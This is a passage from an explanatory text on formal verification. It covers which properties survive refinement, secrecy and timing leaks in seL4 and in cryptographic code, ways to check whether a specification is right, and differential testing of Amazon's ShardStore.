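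A project can also keep both a deterministic reference and a looser specification that the reference refines. `scan` refines `allowed`, so people can run `scan` to see what a correct answer looks like, while the proof for `binary` shows directly that it refines `allowed`. seL4 also has both kinds of specification, but its C code must follow the executable one, down to which thread the scheduler picks. To change the scheduler, the developers must change the executable specification and redo the proofs that connect it to the abstract specification and to the C code. The abstract specification, which allows any ready thread, can stay as it is, and so can every proof that relies only on it. Leaving choices open can weaken security, however, because a program can use an open choice to leak a secret.

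## Which properties carry over from the specification to the code?

Refinement protects every property that a reader can judge by looking at one run at a time, such as "the program never writes to the network after reading a file". Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call these *trace properties*, because a trace is the sequence of states in a run. They treat such a property P as the set of all runs that have it. The proof that the code inherits P is short:

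1. Every run of the specification is in P.
2. Every run of the code is a run of the specification.
3. Therefore every run of the code is in P.

If the code stores its data differently from the specification, the second line is true only after the abstraction function has translated the code's runs, so the conclusion is about the translated states. For the queue stored in an array, "items leave in the order in which they arrived" describes the sequence that the abstraction function produces, whatever the unused slots contain.

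### Code that stops or idles

The same argument covers liveness properties, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", as long as the runs are complete. Clarkson and Schneider make every run infinite and represent a halted program by repeating its last state forever. A server that halts before answering a request then has a run that violates this property, so it cannot refine a specification whose runs all satisfy it.

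A state machine that only lists permitted steps, like the one for IronFleet's lock, also allows runs in which nothing happens. The specification's writer can exclude such runs by adding a *fairness* condition, for instance that a step which stays possible must eventually happen. The proof must then show that the code meets this condition too.

Code can also run forever on steps that match no abstract step. For example, a program moving a queue to a larger array might endlessly copy the same item. To rule this out, the prover names a whole number that falls with every such step, here the number of items left to copy. This number cannot go below 0, so the copying must end.

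### The refinement paradox

Suppose that a machine stores a secret bit, and its specification allows it to output either 0 or 1, whatever the secret is. An observer who sees the output learns nothing. A programmer then writes code that always outputs the secret:

| Secret | Outputs the specification allows | Output of the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The specification allows both outputs in the last column, so the code refines it. Researchers call this the *refinement paradox*. McIver and Morgan reply in *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* that it is not really a paradox, because refinement preserves some desirable properties and not others. Ordinary refinement does not preserve speed either.

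The secret leaks because what an observer can infer from one run depends on which other runs are possible. If the machine uses all the freedom the specification allows, she can't tell from an output of 0 whether the secret is 0, because the machine can also output 0 when the secret is 1. The programmer removed the run with secret 1 and output 0, so an output of 0 now reveals the secret. No trace property can express the requirement that the secret stay hidden, because the run with secret 0 and output 0 is acceptable by itself.

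Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperty* for a property of the whole set of a program's runs. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system has it if the system's set of runs is a member. An important example is *noninterference*, which requires that what an observer sees does not depend on secrets she may not learn. A limit on mean response time is also a hyperproperty. Suppose a service has two possible runs, with response times of 0.2 and 1.4 seconds. The mean is 0.8 seconds, which meets a target of one second. Code that always produces the second run refines the service but misses the target.

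### Hyperproperties that survive

Some hyperproperties survive refinement. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *subset-closed* if every system that has it keeps it when we remove some of its runs, and show that these are exactly the ones that refinement preserves. Two definitions of secrecy fall on different sides of this line:

- *Observational determinism* requires that any two runs that look the same to the observer at the start go on looking the same. With fewer runs there are fewer pairs to compare, so this is subset-closed.
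- *Generalized noninterference* requires that for any two runs there is a third, with the secret inputs of one and the visible events of the other. Removing the third run breaks it.

The machine with the arbitrary bit satisfies the second definition. It has four runs, one for each combination of secret and output. The programmer kept the runs "0, 0" and "1, 1" and removed the other two, which the definition requires. The machine never satisfied observational determinism, because two of its runs can start alike and show different outputs.

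Observational determinism is also easier to prove. Two runs are enough to show a violation, so a prover can take two copies of the program, give them the same public inputs and different secrets, and prove the ordinary invariant that their public variables stay equal. Clarkson and Schneider generalize this to violations that take k runs to show. For example, if a system splits a secret into k shares and outputs one share per run, it takes k runs to show that the system can reveal all of them, and a proof that rules this out needs k copies. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the formal languages and algorithms since developed for such properties.

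Even a subset-closed property can fail to carry over if the abstraction function discards something the observer can see. Suppose the specification returns the set {a, b}, and the code returns the list [a, b] if the secret is 0 and [b, a] if it is 1. The abstraction function maps both lists to the same set. The specification is deterministic and reveals nothing about the secret, yet anyone who receives the list learns it. The prover therefore also has to show that the observer sees no more of the code's states than the abstraction function keeps.

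### Ways to refine without leaking

Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf, in *Non-interference through Determinism*, accept a specification as secure only if it looks deterministic to the observer. They reject the arbitrary bit because a system that is allowed to leak should not count as secure. Every refinement of an accepted specification is also secure, but the requirement excludes some harmless choices. For example, if a program XORs a secret bit with a random key bit and publishes the result, an observer who doesn't know the key learns nothing, but the output still varies from run to run. Mantel (2001), in *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement*, objects that the requirement also forbids common forms of parallelism in the part of the system that the observer sees.

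McIver and Morgan distinguish an arbitrary choice, which the implementer may make in any way, from a random choice with fixed odds. They measure a leak in bits, by how much an observer's uncertainty about the secret can fall. A program that publishes whether a secret number is odd leaks one bit. An arbitrarily chosen bit can also leak one bit, since the implementer may copy it from the secret. A fair coin toss leaks nothing, and in their theory it stays secure because only a fair coin toss refines it. This security depends on the implementer having a reliable source of random numbers.

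Morgan's *Shadow semantics* keeps the arbitrary choice and changes the definition of refinement. The idea appears in Morgan (2005), in *The Shadow Knows*, and McIver, in *The Secret Art of Computer Programming*, explains it with three small programs. Each has a visible variable v and a hidden variable h, both single bits. The *shadow* is the set of values that h could have, as far as an observer who knows the program and has watched v can tell:

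| Program | Possible final values of (v, h) | Shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Set v and h to arbitrary bits, independently | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | {0, 1} |
| Set v to 0 and h to an arbitrary bit | (0,0), (0,1) | {0, 1} |
| Set v and h to the same arbitrary bit | (0,0), (1,1) | {0} or {1} |

The second and third programs both refine the first in the ordinary sense. In the Shadow semantics, a refinement must not shrink the shadow, so only the second refines the first. For the same reason, code that copies the secret does not refine a specification that outputs an arbitrary bit, while code that always outputs 0 does. The XOR program is acceptable too, because every output is compatible with both values of the secret.

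The Shadow semantics rules out some familiar program transformations. Ordinarily, `v = h` followed by `v = 0` is equivalent to `v = 0` alone. Under this semantics, the observer sees v after every step, so the longer program reveals h. An optimizer may therefore remove the first assignment but may not add it. It also may not replace an arbitrary hidden bit with a hidden 0, because an observer who knows the code would then know the value. The shadow records which hidden values are possible but not how likely each one is. If a program outputs a secret bit 99% of the time and the opposite bit otherwise, both values remain possible, though the observer can guess the secret almost perfectly.

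Mantel keeps the definition of refinement and provides operations for refining safely. He models a system as states and events, and an observer sees some of the events. His basic rule is that if the observer cannot distinguish two states, the same visible events must be possible in both. In his example, two visible events and one secret event can each happen at most once, in any order. A designer decides that the second visible event may happen only after one of the other two. If the observer then sees the second visible event without the first, she knows that the secret event has happened.

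Mantel's two operators repair such a decision in opposite ways. One forbids the visible event in every state that looks the same, so here the second visible event has to wait for the first. The other forbids a visible event only if the designer asked for this in all the states that look the same. Secret events can be removed without further changes. Both operators use the security proof for the abstract system to determine which states look the same, so nobody has to redo that proof at each step.

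The operators can give useless results when applied to the arbitrary bit. Suppose that a designer asks to forbid the output 1 when the secret is 0, and the output 0 when the secret is 1. The first operator forbids both outputs in both states, so the machine outputs nothing, while the second forbids nothing. Neither result leaks the secret, but neither is useful to the designer. If she instead asks to forbid the output 1 in both states, the machine always outputs 0. Mantel also proves that each operator changes no more than necessary, provided that the description of which states look alike is as fine as possible. He leaves open how to find such a description in practice. His runs are finite, so his results do not cover liveness.

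*Preserving Secrecy under Refinement* (Alur, Černý and Zdancewic) allows a specification to leak some information on purpose. The user states what the observer can distinguish and which facts are secret. For every run of the code, there must be a run of the specification that looks the same to the observer and from which the observer could deduce at least as much about these facts. For example, a program that reads a secret and sends 0 refines a program that reads a secret and sends it, but not the other way around.

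Alur and colleagues prove this relation by combining two conditions that existing tools can check. Every sequence of visible events in the code must be possible in the specification, as usual, and the code must be able to match every step of the specification, which is a simulation in the opposite direction. Together, these conditions require the code to keep every visible sequence that the specification allows. Code that always outputs 0 is a secure refinement of the arbitrary bit under their definition, but this method cannot prove it because the code never outputs 1. The method is therefore better suited to changes of data and algorithm than to settling choices that the specification leaves open.

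### Information flow in seL4

In 2013, Toby Murray and other members of the seL4 team finished a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code controls the flow of information between programs. They proved the property on the abstract specification and used the existing refinement proofs to extend it to the C code, so they needed a property that refinement preserves.

The existing abstract specification was too loose for this. Because it leaves the scheduler's choice open, code that picked one thread when a secret bit was 0 and another when it was 1 would still refine it. The team therefore wrote a deterministic version with extra state that settles the choices. This state includes the scheduler's queues, the order of each capability's children, and a count of the work done so far, which determines when a long operation pauses to check for interrupts. They kept the looser version for proofs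 that don't need this detail.

The kernel's scheduler also changed. When it scheduled programs by priority alone, one program could signal to another by running or not running at certain times. The new scheduler switches between groups of programs, called *partitions*, on a fixed timetable, and uses priorities only within a partition.

The theorem concerns a system configured according to a policy that lists which partitions may send information to which. If two runs start in states that look the same to one partition and to every partition from which information may reach it, then after any number of steps their states still look the same to that partition. This is a statement about all pairs of runs, so it also holds for the C code. A partition sees its own memory and registers, which are the same at every level of the proof, so the problem with the list of a and b does not arise.

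The theorem assumes that devices do not write to memory on their own and that only the timer interrupts the processor, so device drivers must poll their devices. The most important limitation is that the model represents steps but not how long they take. If a secret determines which part of the processor's cache one partition fills, another partition can find out which part by timing its own memory accesses. The theorem does not exclude this because the kernel's specification does not include the cache. Members of the seL4 group later designed *time protection*, which gives each partition its own share of the large caches, clears the small ones at every switch between partitions, and makes every switch take the same time.

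### Timing in cryptographic code

Cryptographic programs have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose that a server checks whether a 16-byte code attached to a message is the right one:

```python
def equal_fast(a, b):
    for x, y in zip(a, b):
        if x != y:
            return False
    return True

def equal_steady(a, b):
    d = 0
    for x, y in zip(a, b):
        d |= x ^ y
    return d == 0
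```

Both functions return the same results as the specification `a == b` for inputs of equal length, but `equal_fast` stops at the first wrong byte. An attacker who can measure the time precisely can find the first byte in at most 256 attempts, then the second, and so on. For a 16-byte secret, this takes at most 4,096 attempts instead of up to 2^128.

Cryptographers write *constant-time* code, in which neither the branches the program takes nor the memory addresses it uses depend on secrets. They define a program's *leakage* as the list of these branches and addresses, and require two runs with the same public inputs and different secrets to have the same leakage. For a single program, this is a subset-closed hyperproperty. However, proofs about outputs do not cover leakage, so two programs can have equivalent outputs even though only one is constant-time.

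Compilers can therefore break this property without making a mistake. ML-KEM's reference code turns each bit of a secret message into the number 0 or 1,665 like this:

```python
coeff = -bit & 1665
```

If the bit is 1, −1 has all its binary digits set and the result is 1,665. If the bit is 0, the result is 0. A compiler may replace this line with a branch that tests the bit. The branch gives the same results as the original line, so a proof of refinement or a translation validator would accept the change. In 2024, Antoon Purnal of PQShield showed that some versions of Clang did this, and recovered a secret key by timing the compiled program.

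Gilles Barthe and colleagues have extended compiler correctness proofs to cover leakage. One way is to give, for each step of the compiler, a function that computes the leakage of the compiled program from that of the source program. If two runs of the source have the same leakage, the function gives the same leakage for both compiled runs. For a step that unrolls a loop, the function drops the branches that unrolling removes. No such function exists for the step that replaces the mask with a branch, because the source has the same leakage for both values of the bit and the compiled program does not. The Jasmin compiler has a proof of this kind, and in 2020 Barthe and colleagues published a version of CompCert with a proof that it preserves constant-time execution.

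These proofs assume that code leaks information only through its branches and memory addresses. On some processors, the time a division takes also depends on the numbers being divided. Researchers found that versions of ML-KEM's reference code divided secret values by 3,329, which leaked information on such processors even though no branch or address depended on a secret. A prover can also treat the operands of divisions as leaked, but someone must first identify which instructions are a problem.

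### Random choices and linearizable objects

Probabilities are also properties of the whole set of runs. Linearizability, the specification of IronRSL, lets programmers treat a shared object as *atomic*, as if each operation happened at a single moment. *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation* (Golab, Higham and Woelfel, 2011) showed that treating the object this way can give wrong probabilities for programs that make random choices.

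In a small example, three processes share an initially empty register. A writes 0 to it. B writes 1 and, once its write has finished, tosses a fair coin that comes up 0 or 1. C reads the register twice. If C reads the coin's value first and the opposite value second, the round fails and the processes start again with a new register. An adversary controls how fast each process runs and sees the result of the toss immediately.

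If the register is atomic, B's write has taken effect by the time the coin lands. If A's write took effect before B's, C can read 0 and then 1 but not 1 and then 0, so the round can fail only if the coin shows 0. If A's write takes effect after B's, C can read 1 and then 0 but not 0 and then 1, so the round can fail only if the coin shows 1. The chance of failure is therefore at most one half, and the chance of 100 failures in a row is below 10^−30.

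Now replace the register with a linearizable one built from messages. The adversary lets A's write and C's first read begin but holds both up until the coin has landed. Because they overlap B's write, their place in the order may still be open:

| Coin | Order that the adversary arranges | C reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A's write, C's first read, B's write, C's second read | 0, 1 |
| 1 | B's write, C's first read, A's write, C's second read | 1, 0 |

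Every round fails, and the program never ends. The atomic register also allows each of these rounds individually, so no trace property has changed. Woelfel says that replacing an atomic object with a linearizable one gives the adversary more power. *On Linearizability and the Termination of Randomized Algorithms* (Hadzilacos, Hu and Toueg, 2020) shows that any randomized algorithm has a variant that solves the same problem with atomic registers but may fail to terminate with linearizable ones.

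Golab and colleagues proposed *strong linearizability* as a remedy. During a run, the implementation may add operations to the end of the order but may not change the existing order. Once B's write has returned, it has a place in the order, and A's write is either already before it or must come after it. The adversary then has to choose the order of the two writes before the coin lands, as with an atomic register.

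In 2019, Hagit Attiya and Constantin Enea showed that, for finite runs, an implementation is strongly linearizable exactly when a downwards simulation, the kind that works forwards in time, links it to the atomic object. An upwards simulation is enough to prove ordinary linearizability, but it lets the implementation make a choice later than the specification does, and the adversary exploits this delay. Their result does not resolve the refinement paradox, because it compares what an adversary can do with each version, and an adversary who can make the arbitrary bit equal the secret could already do so in the specification.

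Strong linearizability is often impossible to achieve. Welch (2022) reports in *Using Linearizable Objects in Randomized Concurrent Programs* that no crash-tolerant message-passing implementation can provide it for registers that several processes write to. For such cases, *Blunting an Adversary Against Randomized Concurrent Programs with Linearizable Implementations* (2021) describes a way to weaken the adversary. Each operation repeats its opening phase several times, such as asking the other machines for their current values, and then picks one of the results at random. The adversary has to prepare the repetitions without knowing which result will be used. With more repetitions, the probability of a bad outcome gets closer to its value with atomic objects, but each operation also sends more messages.

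## How can a reader tell that the short specification is right?

A programmer who has to specify sorting might write this:

```python
def ordered(a, result):
    return all(result[i] <= result[i+1]
               for i in range(len(result) - 1))
```

Each item of the result must be no larger than the next. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items out of order. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, in *IronSpec* (2024), describe this as a mistake that many newcomers to verification make. The repair is to require the same items as well:

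```python
from collections import Counter

def sort_spec(a, result):
    return ordered(a, result) and Counter(result) == Counter(a)
```

`Counter` records how often each item occurs. Some conditions that sound much the same do not work. For the input 2, 2, 1, the correct result is 1, 2, 2:

| Requirement added to `ordered` | Wrong results it still allows |
|---|---|
| None | Any ordered list, including the empty one |
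| The same set of values | 1, 2 and others |
| The same set of values and the same length | 1, 1, 2 |
| The same items, counting repeats | None |
| The result equals the input | None, but it rules out the correct result too |

An author who has not noticed the gap can find it by trying to prove something that should follow from the specification, such as that the first item of the result is the smallest item of the input. This can't be proved from `ordered` alone, because `ordered` doesn't relate `result` to `a`. With `sort_spec`, the smallest input item must occur in the result, and the first item of the result is no larger than any item after it, so the first item is no larger than the smallest input item. The first item also occurs in the input, so it can't be smaller either.

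The theorem can also be about a single case. Goldweber and colleagues suggest proving that the specification rejects the result [42, 500] for the input [42, 1, 500]. If the proof fails, the specification may be wrong or the verifier may just need a hint, so they advise trying to prove the opposite next. With `ordered`, the verifier can prove that the specification accepts [42, 500], which shows that the specification is wrong.

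### What seL4's security theorems add

The same method works for specifications too long to check by eye, such as seL4's abstract specification. A reader can't confirm just by reading it that no request ever lets one program overwrite another's memory. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proves two theorems about the specification that together come close to establishing this.

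Both depend on a *policy*, which the designer of a system writes. The designer gives every object in the kernel a label, usually the name of the component it belongs to, and lists what each label may do to each other label. There are seven kinds of authority, such as reading, writing, sending messages and "everything". The example of Sewell and colleagues is a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks with different levels of secrecy. A small router manager sets up the connection, and the router itself is a complete Linux system that nobody intends to verify. The theorems cover every request to the kernel:

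- *Integrity*: the kernel changes only what the policy lets the running component change. The component may alter its own objects in any way. It may put a message into the registers of a program that is waiting for one, if the policy lets it send there. A few more rules cover cases such as cancelling a message.
- *Authority confinement*: if all the authority in the system lies within the policy before the request, it still does afterwards.

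Two permitted changes in a row make a permitted change, so integrity extends from one request to any sequence of them. The theorems do not hold for every policy, however. For the running component, Sewell and colleagues assume that

- it does not have complete control over any other component;
- it has complete control over itself;
- if one component may hand capabilities to another, each has complete control over the other, so in practice the two must share a label;
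- it may send any message that an interrupt may send, since an interrupt can arrive while it runs.

The Linux router meets these conditions, but the router manager does not, because its job is to reconfigure the other components. Someone who wants a guarantee about the whole device has to study the manager's code for the steps in which it runs, but can use the theorems for the steps in between, without studying the millions of lines of Linux.

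Integrity and confinement are properties of individual runs, so the refinement proof carries them to the C code. They carry over exactly for the memory of user programs. For the kernel's private data, they hold of the abstract state that the C data represents. This turned out to be convenient because when a program moves its own capability, the C code may change a list pointer in an entry that belongs to someone else. A direct statement of integrity for the C code would need exceptions for these pointers, but in the abstract tree the move affects only the program's own objects.

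The proof took about ten person-months and 10,500 lines. It uncovered no violations, but a previous proof had already found a few in the specification. They came from rights that made little sense, such as read-only capabilities to threads, and the team removed them. The conditions on the policy also revealed a limit on seL4's shortcut for calling a server and waiting for its answer. The shortcut gave the client so much power over the server that the two had to share a label, so components that distrust each other could not use it.

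### Two levels of specification in Hyperkernel

Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues planned for such theorems from the start in *Hyperkernel* (2017). Their kernel has 7,419 lines of C and assembly. A state-machine specification of 804 lines of Python describes what each of 50 system calls and other entry points does. Another 263 lines of *declarative* specification list properties that all 50 must preserve, such as "a process can write only to pages it owns". An SMT solver proves that the C code refines the state machine and that the state machine preserves the properties.

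One of the calls, `dup`, gives a process a second number for a file that it already has open. The kernel keeps a table of these numbers and counts how many entries refer to each file, so that it knows when nobody needs the file any more. Without the checks on its arguments, the specification of `dup` is:

```python
def spec_dup(table, count, pid, old, new):
    f = table[pid, old]
    return {**table, (pid, new): f}, {**count, f: count[f] + 1}
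```

The property that links the two is

```python
def counts_agree(table, count):
    return all(count[f] == list(table.values()).count(f)
               for f in FILES)
```

Suppose the author forgets the `+ 1` and the C programmer makes the same mistake. The code then refines the specification, and the first proof succeeds. But if process 32 has one number for a file and calls `dup`, the table has two entries for the file while the count is still 1, so `counts_agree` fails and the solver reports this case.

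Some system calls decided whether a slot in the file table was free by looking at the count, and others by looking at the file's type, but not every call updated both. The state machine and the C code had the same bug, and checking the property exposed it. Two more bugs concerned the tables that control which memory a device may use. The state machine and the C code both let the kernel reclaim memory while a device's table still pointed to it, which broke the property that these tables never point to a free page.

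The second proof shows that if the properties hold before a step, they hold after it. A property that is never true would pass this test, so Nelson and colleagues also construct a starting state and check that all the properties hold in it.

### A full reference or a list of properties

A reference implementation gives an answer for every input, including those its author never thought about. A list of properties leaves open whatever the author forgot. For sorting numbers, the two properties in `sort_spec` leave nothing open. For compression, the obvious property is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, and these two programs have it:

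```python
def compress(data):
    return data

def decompress(data):
    return data
```

The developers of lean-zip, a compression library covered in a later section, proved a round-trip theorem of this kind, which alone would not show that the library makes anything smaller. Also requiring every output to be shorter than its input does not help, because no program can meet both requirements. There are 2^n strings of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter ones, so two inputs would have to share an output, and no decompressor could recover both. An author can instead require the output to follow a published format, with a slow decompressor as the reference. This also catches a bug that the round-trip theorem misses, where the compressor and decompressor use the same wrong table and no other program can read their files. Even then, common formats such as DEFLATE let a program store data uncompressed,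 so the author still has to measure how well the program compresses.

An author can write both a reference implementation and a list of properties, then check them against each other by proving that the reference has the properties. Amazon's developers did this for Cedar, an access-rule language covered in the next section. The proof is good at catching slips, because an author who forgets to raise a count in one function is unlikely to make a matching error in a property that mentions no functions.

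Proving properties of a specification is a poor way to find its author's wrong beliefs. The largest-sum program in the first section, `slow`, ignores the empty run. If its author adds the property "no run has a larger sum than the result" and again takes "run" to mean a nonempty one, the proof succeeds. The property "the result is never negative" would fail on the list −2, −1, but only someone who had already thought of the empty run would write it.

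Errors in a specification can also cancel out. Goldweber and colleagues examined the specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. Its developers had proved that honest machines never disagree. The specification made the attacker too weak by letting a malicious machine copy other machines' signatures only from certain kinds of message. It also wrongly let such a machine attach honest machines' signatures that it had never received, and let even an honest machine propose a block that already carried enough signatures to be final. When Goldweber and colleagues corrected only the first error, the proof failed, and they constructed a run in which honest machines disagreed.

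### Running the specification

A specification can also be checked by testing, without proving a theorem. *Escaping the Quicksand* (2026) points out that when a test oracle like SibylFS disagrees with a program under test, the mistake may be in either the specification or the program.

Tests taken from a working program can show that a specification is too strict, but not that it is too loose. The function `ordered`, for example, passes all such tests because it accepts every correctly sorted list. *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* (2026) therefore treats a specification that agrees with all observed behaviour as a candidate, and assesses its strength separately. To find a specification that is too loose, testers also need wrong answers that it should reject. *Verus-SpecGym* includes these, and fails a specification that wrongly accepts or rejects even one case.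 The published test vectors for cryptographic algorithms contain mostly right answers, but they suffice for a specification that computes its output, because any output that differs from the right answer is wrong.

### Changing the specification to see whether the proof notices

Suppose that a program correctly computes the absolute value r of a number x, but its specification requires only r ≥ x. The proof that the program meets the specification succeeds. If a tool inserts a minus sign, changing the specification to r ≥ −x, the proof still succeeds. The changed specification is not weaker than the original, because for x = −5 it forbids the result −5, which the original allows. The tester can look at that case, see that −5 is wrong and repair the specification.

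IronSpec automatically tests Dafny specifications by making one small change at a time. It discards any changed version that is equivalent to the original, weaker than it or vacuous, then reruns the whole proof with each of the others. If the proof still succeeds, the code does more than the original specification requires. A person then has to decide whether the difference matters, because a specification may leave a choice open on purpose. The test can miss a mistake that the code and the specification share, because the proof may fail for every changed version.

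IronSpec also has a simpler tool of about 300 lines, which flags a method if its specification never mentions some of its inputs or outputs. It would flag `ordered`, which never uses `a`. Goldweber and colleagues applied these tools, and small proofs like the one about 42 and 500, to 14 specifications. Eight were small examples, mostly with deliberate bugs. The other six came from real verified systems, and all six had bugs, ten in total:

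| System | Bugs | First hint | What the specification allowed, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueSat, a logic solver | 2 | Unmentioned inputs or outputs | Building a formula without using the input |
| Ethereum 2.0 specification | 1 | Unmentioned outputs | Arbitrary values in part of the result |
| AWS Encryption SDK | 2 | Unmentioned outputs | "Encrypting" every message as one zero byte |
| QBFT | 3 | Small proofs | Attaching signatures that a machine never received |
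| Distributed Validator, for Ethereum | 1 | Changed specification | Votes by an attacker that the rules should have excluded |
| daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | Changed specification | Answering certain requests with an error every time |

The systems' developers confirmed all ten specification bugs, and the daisy-nfsd team already knew of theirs. Many of the programs were still correct, but the proof would not have caught errors introduced by a later change. Across all 14 specifications, 61 changed versions survived, and the researchers judged 13 of them to be false alarms. One run on the Distributed Validator took over three hours on 21 servers, mostly to repeat the proof. Finding the bug in daisy-nfsd took one to two hours, including the time to understand the system. Because the researchers picked the systems, the table does not show how common such bugs are in verified software.

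### Does the specification determine one answer?

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, change the program instead of the specification. They call a specification *strong* if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and *weak* if it allows several for some input. Their tool produces evidence that anyone can check again with Dafny:

- For a strong specification, the evidence is a small program that calls the method twice with the same input, together with a proof that the two results are equal. Dafny sees only the method's specification during this proof and not its code, so the proof covers every result the specification allows.
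- For a weak one, the evidence is a second program that Dafny also verifies, and an input on which the two programs give different results.

In one case, a method had to compute how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeded a given distance. The specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 passed. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and steps of at most 1, the original program returns 462.

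Silva and colleagues ran DafnyCert on 3,910 verified methods from two collections that other researchers use to evaluate AI-written specifications. It automatically classified 3,570 of the specifications (91.3%) as strong or weak. The researchers classified four more by hand and left the other 336 to a Claude Code agent, which cost $90 to run. A separate checker and Dafny examined every result, so nobody has to trust the agent. In total, 587 specifications were strong and 3,323 were weak.

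The results contradicted the collections' own labels for 638 methods (16.3%). In the hand-labelled collection, 19 of the 20 disagreements were specifications labelled strong that allow several answers. The other collection based its labels on how a language model had produced each specification. It gives one label to a whole file, which may contain several methods, so part of the overall disagreement is less serious. But in its files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak. The methods in both collections are short exercise problems, and industrial specifications may look different.

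A strong specification can still be wrong. "Return the items in decreasing order" allows only one answer, but it is the wrong one for a caller who needs increasing order. In the hand-labelled collection, Silva and colleagues found a specification that allows exactly one result, but not the one the task describes. A weak specification can be right if, for example, a search may return any matching position. Programmers therefore have to compare what a specification allows with what they intended.

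### Comparing two independent specifications

Two people can also specify the same task separately and try to prove their versions equal. With the two versions of `slow` from the first section, the proof would fail, and the authors would see that they disagree about the empty run. The versions are more likely to contain different mistakes if they take different forms, like the schoolbook formula and the number-theoretic transform that Ho and colleagues related in Lean. If both people misread a standard in the same way, they can still prove their versions equal, and the proof won't reveal the mistake.

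### Someone still has to read the theorems

The theorems are themselves a specification, so they may be wrong too. Goldweber and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a specification matches what its author had in mind. When a theorem demands too much, the proof fails and somebody has to find out why. Demanding too little is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds without alerting anyone to the mistake.

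Theorems about a specification are also easier to judge than the specification itself. Hyperkernel's properties take a third as many lines as its state machine, and a reader can consider each one separately. This advantage shrinks when a theorem relies on long definitions. The integrity theorem fits on a few lines, but its definition of "integrity" has eight rules for kernel objects alone. Sewell and colleagues left the rules that extract authority from the kernel's state out of their paper because they considered them too detailed.

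No check in this section reveals a property that nobody thought of. *It Takes a Village* (2025) observes that network protocol designers rarely write down everything a protocol should guarantee. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), partial specifications are still worth writing where misunderstandings are most likely.

Readers who know what a specification is supposed to mean may also fail to notice that it means something else. One Dafny contract for removing the first item of an array required the result to equal `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which removes the last item. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) have one language model translate the formal text into English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compare the translation with the requirement. They tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages. The 182 faulty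 Dafny contracts among them had all passed verification. On the Dafny pairs, the average of the share of correct contracts accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected was 93.1%, against 84.0% for a single model that saw both texts. Showing the translator the requirement lowered the scores by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The method still rejected 8% to 22% of the correct statements, depending on the language, and it helped the strongest judging models little.

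## How much does testing against a simple model give without a proof?

IronFleet and SymCrypt needed between seven and eight lines of proof for every line of code, and many teams cannot spend that much. A cheaper method keeps the short model and drops the refinement proof. The team generates a large number of inputs, runs the model and the fast program on each, and looks for differences. Programmers call this *differential testing*, and SibylFS uses the same idea for file systems. For a key-value store, a test could look like this:

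```python
import random

def compare(store, steps):
    model = {}
    for _ in range(steps):
        op = random.choice(["put", "delete", "collect"])
        key = random.randrange(10)
        if op == "put":
            model[key] = random.randrange(100)
            store.put(key, model[key])
        elif op == "delete":
            model.pop(key, None)
            store.delete(key)
        else:
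            store.collect_garbage()
        assert store.contents() == model
```

The model is an ordinary dictionary. `contents` is the abstraction function, because it lists the keys and values in the store regardless of how the program has arranged them on disk. Garbage collection, which frees the space left by deleted data, changes nothing in the model, but the test includes it to check that it doesn't lose data.

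The bugs the test can find depend on its inputs. With only ten possible keys, a deletion often hits a key that exists. If the keys were random 32-bit numbers, almost every deletion would look for a missing key, and the test would rarely run the code that removes data.

### ShardStore

ShardStore keeps customers' data on the disks of S3, Amazon's cloud storage service. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) describe testing its 44,048 lines of Rust against models that total 450 lines. For example, the index that records where each piece of data lies on disk is a complicated structure, but its model is a hash table. They wrote the models in Rust too, so that ShardStore's engineers could maintain them. Unit tests also use the models as stand-ins for the real components, which gives engineers a reason to keep the models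 up to date.

Comparing contents after every operation is too strict if the machine can crash or several requests overlap, so the team split the problem into three:

| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| One operation at a time, no crashes | ShardStore and the model hold the same keys and values after each operation |
| One operation at a time, with crashes | Everything that ShardStore had reported as safely on disk is readable afterwards |
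| Overlapping operations, no crashes | The results are linearizable |

A store that never reported any write as safe would meet the second requirement, so the tests also require ShardStore to report every write as safe after an orderly shutdown. The team does not test crashes during overlapping operations because it found no effective way to automate such tests.

When operations overlap, the result can depend on the order in which threads take their steps as well as on the inputs. A tool called Loom runs a small test under every possible ordering of those steps. The largest tests involve more than a million steps, so the team built another tool, Shuttle, which samples orderings at random.

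The tests stopped 16 bugs from reaching customers: five in ordinary operation, five involving crashes and six involving concurrency. In two of the 16, the mistake was in the model.

One crash bug occurred only after an unlikely combination of events. ShardStore starts each block of data with a two-byte marker and a random identifier, and repeats the identifier at the end. In the test, the end of one identifier spilled onto the next disk page, and a crash wiped out only that page. ShardStore then wrote a second block there, whose marker happened to match the lost bytes. The first block now looked complete, so the garbage collector skipped over the start of the second block and lost the second block's data. The developer found the bug before submitting the code for review.

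A failing test is easier to understand if it is short, so the tool repeatedly removes operations and keeps the shorter sequence if it still fails. It shortened one failing test from 61 operations to 6.

Two specialists worked on the models and tests full-time for nine months, and a third for three months. The models and tests are about a fifth as long as the code they check. ShardStore's engineers, who had no background in formal methods, have since taken over most of the work.

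Bornholt and colleagues know of no bug that slipped past the tests into production, but a reviewer caught one that the tests should have found. The tests used such a large cache that they rarely caused a cache miss, and the bug was in the code that handles misses. Once the team made the cache smaller, the tests found the bug too.

### Cedar

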